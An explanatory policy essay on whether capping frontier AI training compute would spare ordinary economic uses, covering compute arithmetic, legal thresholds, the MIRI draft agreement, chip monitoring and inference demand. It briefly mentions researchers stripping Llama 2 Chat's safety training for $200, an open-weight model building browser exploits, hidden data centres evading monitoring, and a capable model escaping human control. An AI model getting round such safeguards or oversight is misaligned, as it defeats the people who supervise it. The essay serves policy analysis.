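# Whether restricting only frontier training compute spares ordinary economic uses of AI

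## Training, inference and the units of computing power

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence, along with data and algorithms, and it is the easiest for governments to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives three reasons: AI hardware is physical, so sellers can withhold it; its quantity is easy to measure; and a few companies dominate key steps of its production. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold because they are easy to copy.

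Some proposals would use that control to limit only frontier training, meaning training runs at or near the largest scale of their day. People could still run existing models and train small ones. Such a training-only restriction could be a universal cap, which binds every state, including those that wrote it, or a selective denial, in which some states withhold chips and computing services from others, the excluded states. Supporters say that ordinary economic use would survive in both cases, because a bank or hospital in an excluded state could still use AI in its work, and the country would lose only the ability to create a more capable general model. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how much computing frontier training and ordinary use each take, and on whether they need the same machines.

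### The stages of a model's life

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Development starts with pre-training, in which the model processes trillions of tokens, many of them from text on the internet. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions.

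The resulting model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use, so developers follow with post-training. One part of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Customers also fine-tune models, often long after release, to fit them to a trade or a language. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Deployment follows, when people put the finished model to use. Each use is called inference and does not change the parameters.

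Training and inference overlap a little even at this level. Reinforcement learning involves inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes post-training as far less compute-intensive than pre-training. That was a fair description of the models the article covered, but it is less accurate for models that go through long reinforcement learning.

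People can use a finished model in several ways. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or fine-tune it. With API access, the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. With cloud rental, customers pay by the hour to use someone else's chips for whatever they like, including training.

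### Counting operations

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and each further zero is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is therefore ten times as large as one of 10^25, which is easy to forget when comparing the figures in different laws. The size of a training run is given in FLOP, while the speed of a chip is given in FLOP per second.

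Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. For training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for model developers. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. Inference needs only the forward pass, so:

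operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The inference formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are divided into blocks, and only a few blocks process each token. A model that uses 30 billion of its trillion parameters at a time requires about 60 billion operations per token for inference. The training formula should also use the active count for such a model. Both formulas omit the work of relating the tokens of a long input to one another, so they underestimate the computation needed for very long inputs.

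One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion operations, or about 7.5 × 10^22. Running it takes 2 × 3.8 billion, or 7.6 billion, operations per token, so a thousand-token answer takes 7.6 × 10^12 operations. Training the model took as many operations as generating about ten billion such answers.

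Dividing one formula by the other shows that, for a simple model of this kind, total inference compute matches training compute once users have processed three times as many tokens as the model saw in training. Here that is about ten trillion tokens. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts the cumulative inference compute of widely used systems at up to several orders of magnitude above their training compute. That is possible but requires heavy use. For this small model, three orders of magnitude would mean about ten quadrillion tokens. A single answer takes a negligible amount of compute compared with a training run, but the total for a whole economy may not be negligible.

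### From chips to operations

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022 and is no longer the fastest. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15.

No training run sustains its chips' peak speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives or while other chips finish their share. The fraction of peak speed that goes into useful work is called utilisation. About 40% is a reasonable figure for large training runs, though the Commission's examples assume 50%. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run, their peak speed and their utilisation. At 40%, one H100 delivers about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching 10^23 operations in 90 days therefore takes about 32 H100s, while 10^25 takes about 3,200 and 10^26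 about 32,000.

Model size alone is a poor guide to training compute. Another of the Commission's examples has only a billion parameters, but its developer used 370,000 H100-hours to train it, or about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is nearly nine times as many as for the model with 3.8 billion parameters.

The connections between chips matter as much as the number of chips. A cluster is a group of chips working as a single system. In pre-training, each chip typically handles part of the data, part of the model or both, and the chips must combine their results before they can start the next update to the parameters. This happens many thousands of times in a run, and one slow link delays the whole cluster. Sastry and colleagues note that AI clusters therefore tend to be housed in large data centres, where the chips can communicate faster.

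Inference is easier than training to spread across locations, because an operator can run many copies of a model at once and the copies don't need to exchange data with each other. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the model's parameters, which is one chip for a small model and can be dozens for the largest.

Memory speed often limits inference. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 3.8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier fills 7.6 gigabytes. An H100 can read roughly 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so it takes about 2.3 milliseconds to fetch them. The arithmetic for that token takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond at peak speed, so with a single user the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Operators avoid much of this waiting by serving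 many users together, because each fetch can then be used for all of them. Processing a long prompt also requires a lot of arithmetic, even for a single user. Still, a chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can be good for inference even if it is mediocre for training.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Since chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same speed. For example, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. The research group Epoch AI counted them as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each, in *AI scaling*, a page that collects its work on the subject.

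US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bits corrects for the fact that chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so without the correction a maker could quote whichever speed suited it. Under the European rules on training compute, the Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training could reach a legal threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

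TPP doesn't account for memory, and H100-equivalents usually don't either, so both are better measures of hardware's capacity for training than for inference. For example, according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6 times over a year, while their capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times.

### Where the law draws lines

A compute threshold is a number of operations, or an amount of hardware, above which a rule applies. The main ones in law or recently proposed are these:

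- 10^23 operations, European Union. A model above this line that can generate language, or make images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The figure comes from guidelines that are not legally binding.
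- 10^25 operations, European Union. The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a model above this line has "high impact capabilities". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.
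- 10^26 operations, California, New York and Illinois. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three. All make large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all require reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Center Forward (2026) records. The other two follow on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), with the Illinois audits starting a year later.
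- 10^26 operations, two American texts with no force today. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above this size, until President Trump revoked it. California's SB 1047 would have put safety duties on models that also cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it.

Crossing any of these thresholds triggers duties, but none of the texts forbids a training run because of its size. Illinois comes closest by barring large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model until they file a disclosure statement, which is paperwork they can complete. Governments also have, or want, powers to stop particular models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, and in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe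 models* that a draft US Senate bill would let Washington block models it finds unsafe.

Which computing counts toward the total is also a legal choice. California counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission also counts some inference. If a developer has a model write 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the computing behind all 100 counts. The Commission excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one. Excluding the parent model could matter a great deal for a cap, because much of a small model's ability can come from computing that its own total leaves out. The Commission also sets a generous limit for people who adapt existing models. They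 take on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A fixed threshold can also become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the figure, though the AI Act requires it to do so when changes in technology make that necessary. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 had similarly complained that its fixed threshold of 10^26 may come to cover routine development and still miss small, efficient models with worrying abilities. Covering routine development under a disclosure law creates some unnecessary paperwork. The consequences would be much more serious under the proposed international agreement to halt work on superintelligence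 (AI that far surpasses people), which would ban training above its upper threshold.

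## The argument for restricting only frontier training

A ban on large training runs needs a stronger defence than a duty to report them. Put in full, its supporters' argument that ordinary users would lose little has five premises:

1. The dangers that would justify denying computing power come from models made in very large training runs.
2. Ordinary economic uses of AI do not need such runs.
3. Governments can enforce the limit without denying anyone the chips that ordinary uses need.
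4. Those who may not carry out large runs can still get useful models.
5. The line stays in place as technology changes.

If all five premises hold, ordinary users lose little, and denial is easier to justify than if it took away AI as a whole. The first premise gives the reason for denial, so if it is false, denial achieves little. If one of the others is false, denial might still work, but ordinary users would lose more.

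### Why restrict the making of models

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating how people sell or use AI, as most safety rules do for other products, would not be enough for the most severe risks. One copy of a finished model runs on little hardware, so inspectors could not find every copy once a developer publishes the parameters or a thief steals them. A single use can also do damage far from where it happens, for example if someone has a model design a pathogen and then shares the design. Training is much easier to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

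Barnett would still let people run existing models, on the ground that none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. If any existing model met this broad definition, people would lose that freedom, and governments would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters. Deleting the model would not be enough, because the parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

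The premise would also fail if small training runs could produce dangerous models, and some evidence already suggests that they could. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A model trained with that little compute could be a serious problem if it were good at designing pathogens. President Biden's executive order allowed for this by setting its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Cheap changes to an existing model matter too. Researchers needed only $200 and one chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The premise is therefore doubtful as a claim about every danger, but it is more plausible for the one that worries MIRI most, a very capable general model that escapes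 human control.

### Using models without making them

Ordinary uses of AI need no large training runs, almost by definition. A bank that uses a model to read loan applications needs only a finished model and hardware to run it on. Customising the model usually takes little computing. By the formula for training compute, fine-tuning a model with 30 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10^19 operations, or about half a day's output from one H100. The premise would fail if finished models became outdated so quickly that ordinary work needed a newly trained frontier model every year or two. A model does not get worse with age, but its knowledge of the world becomes outdated, and the bank's competitors may have a newer one.

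The argument needs its fourth premise because users must also get the finished model from somewhere. A state that may not train large models could run open-weight ones, pay for access to hosted ones or train smaller ones domestically. Its users would be in serious difficulty only if developers stopped publishing parameters, foreign hosts refused them access and the domestically trained models were too weak for the work. Losing just one or two of these options would still leave them with less choice and a poor bargaining position.

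### Enforcing the limit while leaving the chips

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues advised governments to exclude consumer-scale hardware and chips not made for AI from controls on computing power. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules limited to those chips would not affect phones, laptops or most servers. They also advised using such controls only against harms that justify acting in advance, such as those too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They warned that the separation between AI chips and consumer chips might not last, since a determined developer might one day train a dangerous model on many linked gaming chips.

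This advice separates AI chips from other chips, but it doesn't separate training from inference. A company serving a large model to thousands of businesses also uses data-centre AI chips. A training-only restriction therefore needs inspectors who can tell what those chips are being used for, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals all depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough. As a last resort, Barnett writes, states could power off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would end the economic benefits of inference on those chips. If monitoring proved unreliable, a restriction on training could therefore stop all use of the chips.

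*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that governments could keep control of known sites and newly made chips even if the limit fell a long way. Hidden chips are a separate problem. The paper also counts a complete shutdown as a success, because chips without power cannot break the rules, but the policy was supposed to spare ordinary users a shutdown.

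They are less hopeful about finding hidden sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site of that size could complete 10^24 operations in about three days. Sales records, informants and power monitoring would help but also leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them.

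### Whether the line can stay in place

This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and at the fastest rate it would reach that level in less than 14 months. Developers may also get more out of an existing model, without new training, by using more compute each time they run it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two rival countries to show that as hardware accumulates during a pause, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner.

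The effect on ordinary uses also depends on whether the limit tracks the frontier or a fixed level of ability. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute needed for any given ability falls over time, while the compute used to train the best models rises. A limit that rose with the frontier would leave more room for ordinary training, but it would come to allow models with abilities once considered dangerous. Keeping those abilities out of reach would require lowering the limit, which would eventually restrict training that universities and mid-sized companies do for ordinary purposes. Barnett would slow this decline by restricting research into better algorithms, and thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need this.

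### Capping everyone or denying some

A universal cap and a selective denial could use the same threshold and still treat ordinary users very differently, mainly because they are enforced differently. States that join a cap agree to inspections because they want assurance about one another, so their chips can stay where they are and keep serving customers. An excluded state has not agreed to inspections, so other governments cannot inspect its data centres and must rely mainly on withholding chips, including the ones its banks and hospitals would have used for inference. Selective denial can spare those users only if sellers can offer chips that run models well but train them badly, or if the excluded state can use chips that stay abroad.

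Ordinary users' needs also depend on what their competitors have. Under a cap, everyone gives up the same future improvements, so banks in different countries use models of about the same age. Under selective denial, only banks outside the denied country keep getting newer models. Supporters of selective denial therefore have to show that an economy can do without frontier training while its rivals have it, which is harder than showing that today's models are useful.

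Access to models is fairly secure under a cap, at least at first, because existing models stay in use and nobody has a better one to withhold. Under selective denial, the excluded state depends on foreign companies whose governments have already decided to deny it something. Selective denial also protects less as it gives ordinary users more access. The excluded state needs good models to keep the economic cost low, but the frontier keeps advancing elsewhere, so the models it can download or rent keep improving. Eventually one of them may have the abilities that the denial was supposed to keep from it. A cap largely avoids this problem by stopping the supply of more capable models at its source.

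A cap also lets its members slow algorithmic progress by restricting research together. Under selective denial, the denying states' laboratories keep finding better methods, some of which spread. Gan includes this effect in a model where the country that is behind advances partly by learning from the leader. The main difficulty with a cap is political, because the states with the most advanced AI have to restrict themselves.

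### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed proposal for a training cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would try to bring in every other state and might last for decades. They say it would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". They stress that their numbers are guesses for negotiators to revise.

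The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each of the three thresholds. The first column of times assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. The second uses Scher and colleagues' more optimistic assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

| Training operations | Rule above this line | 16 H100s at 40% | 16 H100s, 8-bit, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7.3 days |
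| 10^23 | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored site. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to bring them into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The times in the table explain the choice of 16, since a small team with that many chips could cross the monitoring threshold unnoticed in one to three weeks but would need years to reach the outright ban. The middle threshold, which limits retraining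 of existing models, is less secure, because a patient team could break it in ten weeks to six months.

The agreement has that middle threshold because it would take effect after many capable models had already been released. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could try to stop people from modifying them heavily.

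The draft's limits are low compared with current law. The outright ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for high-impact models and a hundredth of the American threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with caps as high as 10^27. Monitoring starts lower than the ban and would cover the European Commission's small example model, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Its developer would have to hand over the training code, give access to the data, use only techniques from an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would therefore restrict training well below the frontier, though not most fine-tuning.

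The draft makes exceptions for narrow applications. The coalition's technical body could authorise runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other work it judges safe, even above 10^24, though the United States or China could veto its decision. The draft also encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

Even so, the draft goes much further than limiting training. Members would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could cap how many chips the world makes each year. They would switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. They would also restrict research into better general training methods, training spread over many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. MIRI says limiting large runs would be "a solid start", but better algorithms and hardware would keep reducing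 the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They also acknowledge that it would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course is worse in that respect. The research limits would affect ordinary users too, because they cover work on more efficient chips and on better algorithms for inference as well as training. People could keep using today's AI, but much of the work that would have made it cheaper to run would stop or slow down.

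States outside the agreement would fare much worse. Members would refuse them AI chips and chip-making equipment by default, and would need authorisation to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes chips in many everyday electronics. Sastry and colleagues advise against restricting non-AI chips. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues suggest banning that too, along with access to hosted models, if the lighter measures fail. The draft therefore applies a universal cap to members but selectively denies non-members far more than training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three include export controls on AI chips, and only the MIRI draft limits foreign cloud access.

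### Limiting the share of computing instead

Like a cap on the size of training runs, rules on how AI companies divide their computing can favour ordinary use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring American companies to spend a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 70%, on running models for outside customers, rising to 100% during a temporary pause. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share that goes into making models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

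Restricting research that improves capabilities would leave ordinary users with more computing than before. It would also cover the many small experiments behind a new model, which a limit on single runs misses. But auditors would have to separate this research from the rest of each company's work, and Larsen and Dean admit that the category is hard to define precisely. Auditors would also need access to company records, so the method is of little use to governments trying to restrain a state that refuses inspection.

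## What ordinary economic use is and how much computing it takes

So far, ordinary economic use has meant using AI to produce goods and services, as opposed to creating a more capable general model. That definition is based on purpose. A government could instead define ordinary use by scale, as any use that takes little computing, or by capability, as any use of a model that couldn't do serious harm in anyone's hands. The choice hardly matters for the AI that banks and hospitals have run for years, but it matters a lot for AI agents, which now account for much of the demand for computing.

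### Hard cases

The easiest case to classify is a bank's fraud filter, a small model that scores each card payment for signs of theft. Suppose it has 100 million parameters and reads each payment as 100 tokens. By the formula for inference, scoring a billion payments a day takes 2 × 10^19 operations, a little more than one H100 delivers in a day at 20% utilisation. The filter can do nothing else, so it is ordinary under any of the definitions. So is software that looks for tumours in hospital scans. A weather model is slightly harder to classify because the weather service has to train it, but the training run is small by the standards of language models and the model is useful only for forecasting.

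A ministry's chatbot that answers questions about pensions and permits is ordinary by purpose and needs few chips. The ministry has probably downloaded or rented a general model and instructed it to stick to those topics. Someone who removed those instructions could use all of the model's capabilities. Citizens asking about their pensions would not notice which model the ministry chose, but that choice determines whether the chatbot is ordinary by capability.

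Coding agents are harder to classify. Whether their purpose is ordinary depends on the software they write, and the same agents could work on both a payroll system and training code for a new model. A large fleet of them also needs a lot of computing. Their capabilities make them look worse still, because the skill that customers pay for, finding and fixing faults in code, is close to the skill of exploiting them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

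Almost everyone wants to protect drug discovery, and the MIRI draft agreement would encourage it. Yet a model that can design a drug may also be quite useful for designing a poison. Sparing specialised biology models while restricting general ones would still affect biologists, who rely on both. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge using specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

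AI agents that do AI research are the opposite case. Their purpose is what a training-only restriction is meant to prevent, but most of what they do is inference. They read papers, write code and plan experiments by running a finished model. A few agents testing ideas on small models would fit in a university's cluster and count as ordinary by scale. At a large company, their use soon grows beyond that. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured the use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. A rule aimed at such work has to be based on its purpose. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, the AI company Anthropic asked Congress to consider a rule under which significantly more capable frontier models could not be used to improve later ones until a waiting period, initially 60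 to 90 days, had passed.

| Use | Ordinary by purpose? | Ordinary by scale? | Ordinary by capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's fraud filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital image reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weather model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry's chatbot | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Fleet of coding agents | Depends on the software | No | Probably not |
| Agents doing drug discovery | Yes | Depends on how many | Probably not |
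| Agents doing AI research | No | Yes, if there are few | Probably not |

Some familiar uses take much more computing than those at the top of the table. Meta's systems for choosing which posts and advertisements people see are a very ordinary use of AI, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that they took roughly half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's total at the end of that year. Defining ordinary use by scale would exclude those systems long before it excluded a small team trying to build a better general model.

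Supporters promise that a training-only restriction would spare ordinary economic uses of AI. Because this promise concerns what an economy would lose, ordinary use should be defined by its purpose. But the restriction is based on the scale of training, in the hope that scale is a fair guide to capability, and governments that enforce it by withholding chips can control only how much hardware a country has. The promise therefore holds only if ordinary uses need much less hardware than frontier training does.

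### Where AI computing goes

Most of the world's AI computing is not used to train frontier models, which at first sight supports the claim that restricting only that training would spare ordinary uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half in total. The rest likely went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for images, sound, biology and robotics.

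Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the five developers that total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running at the time. The estimates are very uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose range is 1 million to 2.5 million. The five developers' share is likely to rise, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the industry as a whole.

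Even inside these companies, the final training runs that produce released models use a small part of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on computing for inference. By 2025 the split was roughly even. Most of the R&D money goes to experiments, generating training data, and models that are never released.

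*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two, both Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the estimated number of operations behind each released model into chip-hours, which they priced at $1.50 to $3.00 each. Final runs made up 9.6% of R&D computing spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without that family of models. Because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending.

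If OpenAI's ratio from 2024 still held in 2025, final training runs took about 5% of its computing, which is well under 1% of the world's. If the other four developers used a similar share, final runs at all five took less than 2.5% of the world's computing. A rule that stopped only these runs would therefore directly affect very little of what AI chips do.

Under a universal cap, ordinary users might gain computing for a while. If large runs were forbidden, many of the experiments that lead up to them would no longer be useful, and companies could use the chips from those experiments to serve customers. An excluded state would not gain in this way, because it would have no spare research chips to redirect. Most countries have few chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for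 all other countries.

The small share of computing used for final runs can also be misleading, because a frontier run is small only relative to a very large total. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, yet it equals only 0.2% of the world's working stock of chips at the end of 2025. A country with an ordinary share of the world's chips could therefore have enough for such a run.

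Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* derives the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents from chip sales and an index of each chip's inference performance. Much of the gap between that figure and the growth in raw computing comes from newer hardware. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its older H200. The gain in arithmetic speed is much smaller, so a country left with old chips would lose more of its ability to run agents than a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

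### Ten million workers

To estimate how much hardware a whole country would need, suppose ten million workers use a model with 40 billion active parameters, running on H100s at 20% utilisation. Utilisation is usually lower for inference than for training, and 20% is a reasonable round figure for inference.

Each token takes 2 × 40 billion, or 8 × 10^10, operations. If every worker uses 10,000 tokens a day, the country processes 10^11 tokens, which takes 8 × 10^21 operations. One H100 at 20% utilisation delivers about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day, so the country needs about 460 of them. At a million tokens per worker a day, which agents can easily reach, it needs about 46,000.

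If the government switched the larger fleet to training at 40% utilisation, the fleet would complete 1.6 × 10^24 operations a day. It would pass 10^25, the European Union's threshold for high-impact models, in about six days, and 10^26, the American threshold, in about two months.

| Tokens per worker per day | H100s needed | Time to train to 10^25 | Time to train to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460 | 1.7 years | 17 years |
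| 55,000 | 2,500 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1 million | 46,000 | 6 days | 2 months |
| 5.4 million | 250,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

The second and fourth rows are based on actual use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is about 55,000 tokens a day for each of the world's eight billion people, counting both input and output. Many of those tokens go through small models behind search engines, so the comparison is loose, but 10,000 a day is clearly light use by 2026 standards.

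Meta is at the other end. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million per employee per day. Nearly all of that was input, and much of the input was the same files and instructions sent again at each step of a task. A server can store its work on repeated input instead of redoing it. If it does so for 80% of the input, about 5.4 million tokens per employee per day remain to process. A million per employee per day is therefore moderate for a company that relies on agents.

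Few companies are near Meta's level. The research firm SemiAnalysis cites spending data from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business payments. The median customer spends $136 per employee on AI each year, while the figure is about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th. Ramp's customers are also more enthusiastic about technology than most firms. So the first two rows of the table are still the realistic ones for most of the economy.

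They may not stay realistic for long. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, its coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output for business customers in June 2026. Its weekly users had grown 108-fold since February in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. They leave open whether there will be enough work for that many agents. If there is, a country limited to light use would miss a large part of what other countries use AI for.

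### What the example leaves out

The example simplifies a good deal, and the simplifications don't all push in the same direction.

This estimate spreads demand evenly over 24 hours. If the whole country worked the same eight hours, it would need three times as many chips, or about 139,000 for heavy use, and they would be idle for the other sixteen. If the fleet were used for training only in those idle hours, at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three nights without reducing service during office hours. Agents that work through the night would use some of this idle capacity.

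The example also assumes old chips and 16-bit arithmetic, which exaggerates how fast the heavy fleet could train. Epoch AI has a more detailed model of inference, adjusted to match 111 test runs, that includes the time chips spend moving data. In that model, a rack of 72 newer GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, generates about 400,000 tokens a second while processing eight times as many input tokens. Scaled to a model with 40 billion active parameters, about 40 such racks could serve the heavy users. Together, those racks have the 16-bit speed of only about 7,200 H100s, largely because they do most of their inference in faster 4-bit arithmetic. They would need 40 days, instead of six, to train a model using 10^25 operations.

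However, that calculation assumes short requests, and agents often work with very long ones, which take more computing. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, Epoch AI's figures imply that the same chips process only about a third as many tokens in total. The country would then need about 110 racks, which could perform 10^25 operations in two weeks.

Utilisation may also be lower than 40%. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At those rates, the fleet of 46,000 would need 1 to 2.5 weeks to reach 10^25, and 10 weeks to 5.5 months to reach 10^26. All these times assume a single cluster, not chips scattered across hundreds of office buildings, and they cover only the final run. As the spending figures show, a developer that had to work out its own methods would first need several times as much computing for experiments.

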